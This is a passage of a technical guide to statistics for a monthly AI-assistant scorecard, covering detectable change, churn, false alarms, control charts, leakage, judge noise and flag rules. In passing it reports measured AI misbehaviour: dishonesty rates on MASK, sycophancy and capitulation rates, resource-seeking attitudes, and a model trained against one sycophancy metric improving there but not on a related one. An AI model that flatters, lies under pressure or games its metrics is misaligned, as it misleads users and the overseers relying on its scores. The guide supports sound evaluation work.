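The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. In the running example, pairing reduces it from about 5.5 points to 3.2. Raising the chance of detection to 90% multiplies it by 1.16, which gives 3.7 points.

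Month-to-month tests can miss slow changes that matter. If the share of wrong answers rises by one point every month, no single monthly comparison is likely to detect it, but the total increase after a year is 12 points. The team should therefore also compare each month with a fixed baseline, such as the month of the last major release.

Asking each question several times reduces the noise from the model's own randomness. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable change, with *K* answers per question in each month, is

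2.8 × √[ (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K* + *σ*₂²/*K*) / *n* ]

Here *ω*² measures how much the true change varies between questions, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² measure how much repeated answers to the same question vary in each month.

To estimate these, the company could run October's assistant twice on the same day. Suppose 90 of the 1,000 labels differ between the two runs. The model's randomness contributes about 0.09 to the paired variance of 0.129 per question, leaving 0.039 for *ω*². Averaging five answers per question would lower the minimum detectable change from 3.2 points to 2.1. Collecting one answer to each of 5,000 different questions would lower it to 1.4 with the same total number of answers, but the company would need 4,000 more questions.

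Wang similarly found that, in paired comparisons on many benchmarks, the model's randomness usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, two typical models need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

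### Comparing a model with itself

A team can check its error bars by comparing two runs of the same model, which should show no difference beyond chance. Kaplan did this for 40 set-ups, treating the six wordings of each question as one cluster. On his 30 questions about unneeded resources or influence, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points in either direction, and the average difference was 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

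With the 30 groups of questions, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and what the test measured. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, it was about 3 points, because the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and so its results varied little. With reasoning off, it was 6.5 to 8 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the aligned answer about 63% of the time, it was roughly 8 to 11 points. With a separate set of 35 harmful requests, each worded only one way, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

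The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many groups. Kaplan measured attitudes rather than factual answers, so a scorecard team shouldn't copy his figures, but it can repeat his procedure on its own test with one extra run.

In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan also found that an overall score can hide a change in one behaviour. After harmful fine-tuning, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although the resource-seeking score dropped by about 18 points. When he wrote new questions for that behaviour, the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher follows up a result because it was large, since the largest results tend to be partly due to chance. A metric that looks alarming one month will therefore often look less alarming on a retest, even if nobody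 has fixed anything.

### Changes that cancel out

A model's answers can change even when its average score is stable. Churn is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction. In the running example it is 13%, although the wrong-answer share rose by only 3 points. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term negative flip for a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Users notice negative flips most because something that used to work has stopped working.

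Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured churn across GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the same 900 questions, 50 times each, and changed only the model name in the request. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions tested. They compared three pairs of models on three benchmarks, and all nine comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses.

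| Change of model and test | Net change | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

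When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, their procedure found almost no reliable changes, so noise can't explain these results. The rates of reliable change are probably higher than on most tests, though, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong.

They also drew one answer per question at random, to imitate a single run. In the last comparison in the table, 32 of the 300 questions improved and 31 became worse. A team would have seen almost no change in the average, although 21% of the results had flipped. Across all nine comparisons, only 45% of the reliable changes appeared as a flip in the right direction, and about half of all flips reflected a reliable change in that direction. Newly wrong answers from a single run are therefore worth investigating, but the team should repeat each question several times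 before treating it as a regression.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found even more churn in small open models. Each model answered 2,000 exam questions ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but answers became reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points and results changed on 21% of the questions, although some of the paper's other counts imply about 30%. The overall gains hid declines in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

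Cacioli's standard is looser than Xu and Wu's. It counts a question as changed if the number of right answers in ten shifts by at least two, and a question that a model gets right half the time will shift that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. But 71% of the changed questions for Llama and 84% for Qwen shifted by at least four answers in ten. Comparing a single run of each Llama model at temperature zero missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the flips it showed were on questions with no reliable change.

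Flips also occur when the model hasn't changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, reran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions at temperature zero. Repeating the run flipped 1.3% of the results, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%, because tiny rounding differences can change which word the model outputs.

They then tested versions that reduced computation by storing numbers less precisely. Two of these versions had nearly the same churn but very different outcomes.

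| Version | Results flipped | Change in accuracy | *p*-value for a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| KV-FP8 | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |

In the FP8 version, about 1,100 questions went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. In KV-FP8, about 1,240 became wrong and 1,040 became right. An alarm based only on churn would have treated the two versions alike, and a rule that ignored declines of less than 2 points would have missed the decline in KV-FP8. A scorecard should report the net change with its paired interval and show churn separately beside it.

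Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to flip, since they lengthen the test without helping to detect a change. On one benchmark, removing the questions whose results stayed the same in ten slightly randomised runs nearly halved the test and kept 86% to 89% of the flips. A scorecard team could use the shortened set for quick checks between reports, but would still need the full set for the monthly figure, because removing questions changes the score.

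### False alarms across many metrics

Suppose a scorecard has 12 metrics, none of which has really changed, and the team tests each at the 5% level every month. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Over a year, the team should expect about seven false alarms. Metrics computed from the same answers, such as the wrong-answer share and the refusal share, are not independent. This doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but they will tend to come in the same months.

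The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of metrics, so with 12 metrics each *p*-value has to be below 0.42%. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by 12, the next smallest with 5% divided by 11, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value that misses its threshold.

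The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged metrics to 5%. It ranks the 12 metrics from smallest *p*-value to largest, finds the highest rank *k* whose *p*-value is at most *k* × 5%/12, and flags every metric up to that rank. The table shows a hypothetical month in which the wrong-answer share ranks third.

| Metric | *p*-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
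|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation rate | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| Faithfulness error rate | 0.6% | 0.42% | 0.45% | 0.83% |
| Wrong-answer share | 1.1% | 0.42% | 0.50% | 1.25% |
| Nine others | 20% or more | 0.42% | 0.56% or more | 1.67% or more |

Bonferroni and Holm flag only the capitulation rate, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three. If the wrong-answer share had been the only metric to move, none of the methods would have flagged it. Reducing false alarms also lowers sensitivity. With the Bonferroni correction, the minimum detectable change for this row rises from 3.2 points to about 4.2.

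For most scorecards, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is probably better, because a false alarm usually leads to only a few hours of reading answers. A team can also retest any metric that looks worse, using new questions and both versions of the assistant. An unchanged metric has about a 0.1% chance of being significant in the same direction in both tests. Rerunning the old questions is less convincing, because it averages out randomness in the model's answers but not luck in the choice of questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes paired comparisons, clustered errors and corrections for multiple tests.

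Combining all the metrics into one score would also avoid the problem, but it could hide a change in one of them. Kübler and colleagues therefore use three tests. One pools all the questions, one uses the largest standardised drop on any single benchmark, and the third combines the benchmarks' separate *p*-values using Fisher's method. For one version of Llama whose average accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, the pooled *p*-value was 21%, but the other two were about 1.3%. This is only weak evidence of a decline concentrated in some benchmarks, because they tested ten versions of that model.

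Li found the same weakness in continuous monitoring. When a simulated decline affected only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, but one that tracked each topic separately did. Tracking topics separately means running more tests, so it also needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Checking daily instead of monthly

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one planned look at the data. A team that runs the same test every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year for each unchanged metric. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated on an endless stream of data. The rolling *z*-test in Li's experiments did so. Daily monitoring therefore needs a method designed for repeated checks.

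A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots each new value against a centre line and two limits, usually three standard errors above and below the line. If the process hasn't changed, about one point in 370 falls outside the limits by chance, which is roughly one every 30 years for a monthly metric and one a year for a daily metric.

The limits depend on what varies from one point to the next. If a daily production sample contains 1,000 new questions and the usual error rate is 25%, the limits are 20.9% and 29.1%. On a fixed test set, the questions don't vary, so those limits would be too wide. If two runs of the same assistant differ on 90 labels, as assumed above, the standard error from the model's randomness is only 0.67 points and the limits are 23% and 27%, so November's 28% would be outside them.

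A basic control chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up instead:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + current value − usual value − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.35 points and an alarm level of 3, a fixed-test score that stays at 26% instead of 25% adds 0.65 to the running total each month. The total passes 3 in the fifth month and triggers the alarm, although no single value has left the 23% to 27% band. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes using such alarms to detect shifts in deployed models, for example in hallucination rates or refusals.

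A team has to calibrate its control charts on data from a stable period, and the settings may not suit another model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested alarms for deterioration within long conversations. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini detected only 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A different rule detected more, but it raised false alarms in 6 of 12 stable conversations with Llama. Teams should recalibrate their charts after every major model change.

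Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks the results. One example is Li's betting scheme for anchor sets, which needs a baseline but no separate stretches of unchanged data to set the alarm level. Li compared it with the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM. After careful calibration, Page–Hinkley kept false alarms within its limit but detected the switch to a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% of runs. The betting scheme detected the switch in all 60 runs.

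Sequential tests can also be slow. Farran's sequential monitor, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate, detected about as many changes as the best alternatives on a standard set of simulated data. But it took much longer to detect changes that affected only part of the data.

| Method | Best suited to | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | One planned monthly comparison | Chance of a false alarm at that look | Too many false alarms if repeated daily |
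| Control chart | Regular checks of a stable process | Average time between false alarms | Needs recalibration for each model |
| Sequential test | Frequent checks with no fixed end | Chance of any false alarm, however long it runs | Can take longer to detect a change |

A small team can use paired tests for the monthly report and add a control chart for one or two daily production metrics. A sequential test is worth the extra work if an alarm would automatically page staff or switch off a feature, because people would soon ignore an alarm that was often false.

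### What "no change detected" allows a report to say

A non-significant result does not show that nothing changed. The unpaired comparison of October and November was not significant, but its interval included a rise of almost 7 points, so it would be wrong to call the assistant "stable" on that evidence.

To support a claim of stability, the team can report an equivalence bound, as Kaplan does. This is the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method tests for a rise and a fall separately, each at the 5% level. Suppose that in December the model starts answering 55 questions wrongly and stops answering 52 others wrongly. The change is +0.3 points, the 90% interval is −1.4 to +2.0, and the equivalence bound is ±2.0 points. For the unpaired comparison of October and November, the bound would be ±6.2 points.

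The team should decide in advance how large a change would matter. If that margin is 2.5 points, December's result supports the statement "no change larger than 2.5 points". A result with a bound of ±6.2 points is too imprecise to support that statement, so its row should read "inconclusive". Xu and Wu make the same distinction for individual questions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were practically equivalent on 55.7% of the instruction-following questions, while 24.7% were inconclusive even after 50 answers from each model.

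The statement also has to include the test conditions. Kaplan found that one model showed no detectable change with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with reasoning off. For December, the company could write, "On the fixed test set, at the usual reasoning setting and with the same judge, the wrong-answer share changed by no more than 2 points from November."

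## Choosing which metrics to trend and setting targets and flags

Besides correcting for multiple tests, a team can reduce false alarms by plotting fewer metrics. Readers tend to look for a reason behind every rise and fall in a trend line, so a metric is only worth plotting if its movements usually reflect more than noise.

### Five admission tests

A metric should pass five tests before it gets a trend line.

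1. The team expects to keep the questions, formula and grading prompt unchanged for at least a year.
2. The value has room to get both better and worse.
3. The minimum detectable change is smaller than the change that would matter to the company.
4. People have checked the judge's labels for this particular metric.
5. The questions are unlikely to have leaked into the model's training data.

A metric that is unsuitable for trending may still belong on the scorecard. The team can report its current value without comparing it with earlier months, or use it only to flag when the value has crossed a threshold.

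Dishonesty figures for Grok, xAI's family of models, show why a metric's definition has to stay fixed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27% on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 0.67% for a later model, but on a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-playing as lying. The new rule is sensible, but the two figures can't go on the same trend line because the published results don't show how much of the drop came from a change in the model and how much from the new rule.

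### A sycophancy rate of 0.01%

xAI's sycophancy figures fail the second test as well. The table combines results from the two cards above with those in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Changes its answer after a misleading hint | Gives substantially different replies to users with opposite beliefs | Loses accuracy after misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
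| Grok 4 | 7% | 36% | – |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 19% | – | – |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 23% | – | – |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 4% | 35% | – |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | 0.01% |
| Grok 4.6 | – | – | 0.04% |

The older cards use decimals, so their "0.04" means 4%, which is 100 times the 0.04% in the August 2026 card. A reader who copied the numbers into one column without checking the units would see no change between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6.

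The rate quadrupled from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, but the increase was only 3 answers in 10,000. If each figure were a simple share of answers to a separate set of questions, a test would need about 44,000 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An improvement on 0.01% would be even harder to detect.

The figure also differs from a capitulation rate because xAI defines it as the average drop in accuracy compared with a neutral prompt, so gains and losses can cancel. If, in a test of 10,000 questions, the misleading context turned 101 right answers into wrong ones while 100 wrong answers happened to become right, the drop would be only 0.01%.

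Grok 4's score of 7% on the older test was low enough to make the rise to 19% and 23% obvious. The score on the test with opposite beliefs is 35%, so it has room to rise or fall. The newest of the three measures is the least suitable for a trend line, though it could work as an alarm.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models' scores on it are too similar to tell the models apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also require the top scores to be close to the highest the test seems to allow. They call a test stagnated if the scores are bunched at a lower level, because a better kind of model might still spread them out.

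They measured the bunching on 60 benchmarks with an index based on the best and fifth-best scores:

index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more).

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the top scores on a 1,000-question test are 92% and 90%, the index is 0.93 (very high), but it would be 0.09 (low) if the formula used all 1,000 questions. When they tried the full count, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept the same saturation level. The ranking is therefore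 more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that private test sets were no less saturated than public ones. Their sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence. The finding is still plausible, because keeping questions secret stops models from memorising them but not from getting better at that kind of question.

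A scorecard follows one assistant, so its team needs a simpler check than the index. A metric's current value should be at least two or three minimum detectable changes away from the best possible score. If the assistant failed 2% of 1,000 questions, and the questions differed between months, the minimum detectable change would be about 1.8 points, so the team could barely detect a fall to zero. November's wrong-answer share passes the check easily, at 28% with a minimum detectable change of 3.2 points.

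The best possible score may be well below 100%, as it was on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built from real software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* why it had stopped reporting the scores. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct code might have scored no more than about 84%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, accordingly advises against defining saturation by a fixed score.

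Saturation can be good news. If the test is sound and the assistant now passes nearly all of it, the company has solved that problem and can keep running the test to detect whether it returns.

### Leakage

A question has leaked if it, or something close to it, has entered the model's training data. The model may then recall the answer instead of working it out, and the score will overstate how well it handles new questions. OpenAI found that models trained on SWE-bench Verified problems were more likely to solve them, because the training had given them details that the task descriptions left out.

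*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leakage from optimising a model towards a benchmark without seeing its questions. The researchers gave four public base models (models that have only been pre-trained) a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some models produced other questions from the same benchmark, including the options and answers. The paper proposes recalculating the score with every leaked question marked wrong.

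Suppose 80 of November's 1,000 questions had leaked and the assistant got 70 of those right. Marking all 80 wrong would lower its accuracy from 62% to 55%. This is a worst case, because the assistant would probably have answered some of the 70 correctly without the leak. Leaving out the 80 questions gives 550 out of 920, or 59.8%, which is a fairer estimate if the leaked questions were about as hard as the others.

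Removing exact copies of the questions from the training data isn't enough, because paraphrases, discussions and partial solutions can remain (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026). According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones written by specialists. Most of the useful information from an old public test may therefore come from a small number of hard questions, which would make the overall score less precise than the total number of questions suggests.

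New test questions make memorisation less likely. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for memorisation by having three leading models reconstruct hidden parts of test questions. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

A company's private questions can leak as well. An employee may post them in a public code repository, or an engineer may fine-tune the assistant on last month's mistakes. The team can keep a reserve of 200 similar questions and run it twice a year. If the assistant improves on the main set but not on the reserve, the main set has probably leaked, or the team has tuned the assistant to it. However, the team can detect only gaps of roughly 7 points or more this way.

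### Signal, noise and the judge

A precise metric is still useless if it gives good and bad versions of the assistant the same score. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures both how well a metric separates models and how precise it is. Signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of its training, also divided by the average.

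They then checked whether each benchmark's scores ranked 25 training datasets in the same order for small models as for larger ones. The ratio of a benchmark's signal to its noise predicted how well the rankings agreed, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise predicted this alone. HellaSwag had little noise but also little signal, while ARC Challenge had a lot of both.

A scorecard team can adapt the method by using past versions of its assistant known to differ in quality. If the versions' wrong-answer shares range from 22% to 34% and repeated runs of one version have a standard deviation of 0.67 points, the ratio of the range to the standard deviation is 12 / 0.67, or about 18. A metric with a ratio of 1 or 2 would need far more questions. The team still needs the minimum detectable change, because every run uses the same questions and so the ratio leaves out variation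 from the choice of questions. Wang criticises the same omission in comparisons of training checkpoints.

Two teams have used similar criteria to choose benchmarks for small models. For a Portuguese model, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that only three benchmarks had both a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio and scores that rose steadily with training. For a Hindi model, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes dropping benchmarks that were noisy or didn't follow progress. Both define the signal as the average score, so a benchmark stuck at 95% would have a good ratio. Requiring scores to rise with training corrects for this.

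More questions can't always make up for a weak judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied benchmarks on which a language model rates each answer from 0 to 5. The noise floor ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the questions, while the median reported improvement was 0.28. Part of the noise came from judges favouring particular systems, and adding questions doesn't average that out. Two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. One judge couldn't reach a slightly higher standard of reliability with any number of questions.

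Keeping the same judge every month helps, but the study found that such ratings don't distinguish well between similar systems, and successive versions of an assistant are similar. The problem came from rating answers one at a time, so a judge that compares two months' answers side by side may do better.

A judge's rank can also depend heavily on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a benchmark for matching people's preferences and nineteenth on one for identifying correct answers.

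### Verdicts on eight candidates

The table applies the tests to eight metrics that a company might consider for its assistant.

| Candidate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | Trend | It can move in both directions, and the test can detect a change of 3.2 points. |
| Guess rate | Report without a trend | It can rise even when the assistant improves. |
| Faithfulness error rate | Trend | It passes if the documents stay fixed and the row also shows the number of claims per response. |
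| Capitulation rate | Trend | It passes with about 1,000 challenged answers. With 200, only changes of about 13 points would be detectable. |
| Flattery in open advice, rated 0 to 5 | Report without a trend | The judge's noise is probably larger than a typical monthly change. |
| Production rate of fabricated facts | Alarm only | At 50 cases per 100,000 turns, a sample of 20,000 contains only about 10. |
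| User ratings | Alarm only | A rise could mean better answers or more flattery. |
| Score on an old public test | Alarm only | The questions have probably leaked, but a sudden fall would still suggest a fault. |

An alarm threshold should be high enough that random variation rarely triggers it. If the production sample normally contains 10 fabricated facts, the team could set the alarm at 20, which an unchanged assistant would reach in about one month out of 300.

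These verdicts depend on how the team measures each behaviour. A company that needs a trend for sycophantic advice could replace the rating with the share of paired disputes in which the assistant tells both narrators they are not at fault. Each pair then gets a yes-or-no result, and the stories stay fixed. If the wrong-answer share fell to 1% or 2%, it would have too little room to show further improvement, and the company would need harder questions.

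### Three ways to set a target

The first version of November's row had a target of 25%, the same as October's value. An unchanged assistant would miss that target in about half of all months. The company can base a better target on the harm that errors do to users, or on the results of the assistant's previous version or another model.

**User harm.** The company decides how much harm it can accept and works back to an error rate. Suppose customers ask 50,000 factual questions a month, one wrong answer in 20 leads to a support case, and staff can handle 150 such cases a month. The highest acceptable error rate is then 150 / (50,000 × 0.05), or 6% of real answers. The fixed test is harder than real traffic, so the company has to convert this rate to an equivalent test score. If 4.7% of real answers were wrong in a month when the test error rate was 25%, and the two rates rise in proportion,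 6% corresponds to about 32% on the test.

Of the three methods, only this one starts from how errors affect people, and the acceptable rate it gives doesn't rise when the assistant gets worse. But it depends on several guesses. For example, if one wrong answer in 10 led to a support case, the acceptable rate would be 3% instead of 6%, and the assistant's error rate would already be above that.

**The previous version's rate plus a tolerated loss** can serve as the target. If the company accepts a loss of 3 points from October's 25%, the target is 28%. This method needs only results the team already has, from the same test and judge. But small losses accumulate. A team that resets the baseline after every release could lose 3 points each time and reach 37% after four releases without missing a target. The team should keep one baseline until it deliberately chooses another.

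How large a loss to tolerate is also a matter of judgment. Kübler and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for treating accuracy losses of up to 2 points as negligible without considering statistical error. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points and finds all 28 pairs of its top models equivalent. October and November would also be equivalent under that margin, because the 90% interval for the paired change, 1.1 to 4.9 points, falls within it. But the change is statistically significant and means 30 more wrong answers per 1,000, so the company has to decide whether it could defend those additional errors to its customers.

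The company runs a **comparison model** on the same test and requires its assistant to do at least as well. The comparison model's score shows what is currently achievable, and if the questions are unusually hard, both models' scores will fall. However, the comparison model may not be good enough for the company's users, and its provider may change or withdraw it.

Whether a model meets a target can depend on which model the target is based on. On an internal test of unsupported claims, xAI reports a hallucination rate of 1.7% for Grok 4.6. That is half the rate of Claude Opus 4.8 (3.4%), but higher than the rates of GPT-5.5 (1.1%) and xAI's own previous model, Grok 4.5 (0.98%). Grok 4.6 would meet a target based on Opus 4.8 but miss one based on Grok 4.5, unless xAI accepted an increase of at least 0.7 percentage points.

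It makes sense for most companies to base the limit on user harm and the target on a fixed earlier version. Occasional checks against a comparison model can show whether the target has become too easy. If the harm estimate describes true error rates, the team has to convert it into the rate its judge would report.

A target should state which products it covers. According to the critical blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI adopted a 50% threshold for dishonesty on MASK in 2025 and a week later announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a 71.9% dishonesty rate. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. That may be a good reason for a different threshold, but it would have been more convincing if xAI had written the exception into the framework beforehand. xAI later described Grok 4.5's dishonesty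 rate as a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result.

### The flag rule

Suppose the company set a target of 28% and a limit of 32% before it ran November's test. The team checks the following conditions in order and uses the first one that applies.

| Flag | Condition |
|---|---|
| Grey | The measurement is missing or broken |
| Red | The current value is above the limit |
| Green | The whole 95% interval is at or below the target |
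| Amber | None of the above |

October is green because its whole interval, 22.3% to 27.7%, is below the 28% target. November is amber because its interval, 25.2% to 30.8%, extends above the target, so the true rate may well be above it too. A rule based only on the current value would make November green, because 28.0% exactly meets the target.

Under this rule, a green flag requires strong evidence that the assistant meets the target. If its true rate were 28%, it would get a green flag only about 2% to 3% of the time. But on 1,000 questions, the measured rate has to be 25.3% or lower for a green flag, so an assistant with a true rate of 25% would be flagged amber in about 40% of months even though it meets the target. With 4,000 questions, the cut-off would be 26.6% and the same assistant would almost always be green. A team that sees too many amber flags should therefore consider a larger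 test before it relaxes the target.

The condition for red is a compromise. If the whole interval had to lie above the limit, the measured rate would need to reach about 35%, and an assistant with a true rate of 34% would get no red flag in about three months out of four. If any overlap with the limit were enough, the flag would turn red at a measured rate of about 29.2%, and small samples would be red most of the time. Under the rule above, an assistant with a true rate of 30% gets a red flag in about 8% of months.

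For metrics where higher is better, such as the share of valid corrections accepted, the team reverses the directions. If the target is a range, as it is for validating users' feelings, the flag is green only if the whole interval lies inside that range.

The colour shows whether the level is acceptable. A separate mark shows whether it has changed, and can be "better", "worse", "stable" or "unclear". November gets "worse" if its rise is still significant after any correction for multiple metrics. A change that isn't significant counts as "stable" if its equivalence bound is within the company's margin, and as "unclear" otherwise.

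Reporting a metric's status against its target separately from its monthly change shows when a green row, one that meets its target, is getting worse. The team then has time to find the cause before users notice. A row can also be red but stable, which suggests an old problem rather than one introduced by the latest update.

A grey flag marks a month when the team can't trust the number, for example because the judge failed its anchor check or half of the test ended in server errors. The row should not keep last month's colour, because readers would assume the team had measured the metric again.

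Teams sometimes discover such problems later. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that a settings error had limited the multilingual refusal tests in its earlier model cards to English prompts. A scorecard should mark those earlier months grey. xAI also corrected four results in the Grok 4.6 card, including the dishonesty rate, five days after publishing it. A scorecard needs a similar record of revisions. Someone other than the row's owner should approve each grey flag, since an owner could use it to hide a bad month.

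### One score for everything

Executives often ask for a single composite score, and there are reasonable arguments for one. It takes seconds to read, and testing one number a month produces far fewer false alarms than testing twelve. It can also reveal a small decline across all metrics. If ten independent metrics each worsen by one standard error, probably none of the changes will be significant on its own, but the average will have worsened by more than three of its own standard errors.

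The main argument against it is that the weights can decide the result. Suppose a company averages three error rates.

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | 25% | 28% |
| Faithfulness error rate | 10% | 8% |
| Capitulation rate | 30% | 26% |
| Composite, equal weights | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Composite, weights of 70%, 15% and 15% | 23.5% | 24.7% |

The composite shows the assistant improving under equal weights and getting worse under the other weights. Neither set of weights is wrong, but choosing one means deciding how many wrong answers count as much as one unsupported summary, and most readers of the composite won't know that anyone made that decision.

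An alternative is to give the whole scorecard the colour of its worst row. This prevents a good result from cancelling a bad one, but it raises too many false alarms. If 12 healthy, independent rows each have a 10% chance of being amber in a given month, the overall flag will be amber or worse 72% of the time.

A count such as "1 red, 3 amber, 8 green" is nearly as short as a single score and loses less information. A company that wants a composite score should publish the weights, show the rows underneath and give the composite no flag. It should also exclude rows that failed the admission tests from the composite. Heineman and colleagues found that dropping noisy subtasks made averages more reliable, sometimes with fewer than half of the original questions.

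### How a target can corrupt its metric

Once people have to meet a target, they may improve the number without improving what it stands for. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy. It can happen on a scorecard even when everyone involved is honest.

Choosing the best-scoring version on a fixed test set is enough to make a model look better than it is. Suppose a team tries ten system prompts on the test set and keeps the one with the lowest wrong-answer share. If the prompts are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.8 points, the winner will look about 1.2 points better than the average of the ten. That improvement will disappear on new questions. The team should select the prompt on one sample and report results from another, as it does when choosing a judge.

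Training a model against the metric has a stronger effect. For Grok 4.20, xAI had a language model judge the severity of undesirable behaviour, including sycophancy, and lowered the reward accordingly. Compared with Grok 4, the share of answers that changed after a misleading hint fell from 7% to 4%, but the share of replies that varied with the user's beliefs fell only from 36% to 35%. A team that tracked only the first metric would have reported a large improvement.

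This shows why a team should keep at least one measure of each behaviour out of training, preferably with a different judge. It doesn't prove that xAI trained towards the test, and some of the benefit spread beyond it. In simulated conversations, the model's rate of validating users' delusions was 2%, down from 8% for Grok 4.1, and xAI links the drop to its training against sycophancy.

Pursuing one metric can also harm another. Grok 4.1 had top scores for emotional intelligence, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that pursuing them made the model more eager to please. Sycophancy rose in the same release, but xAI published no experiment that separates the effect of this pursuit from that of other changes to the model. xAI also found that training against sycophancy reduced it, so the rise might have been larger without that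 training.

Pairing rows, such as wrong answers with refusals, limits the damage. The team should also decide in advance when to retire a metric, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. Repeating the five admission tests once a year and after every major model change would catch most metrics that are no longer informative.

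## Using the scorecard to release, hold, roll back or repair a model

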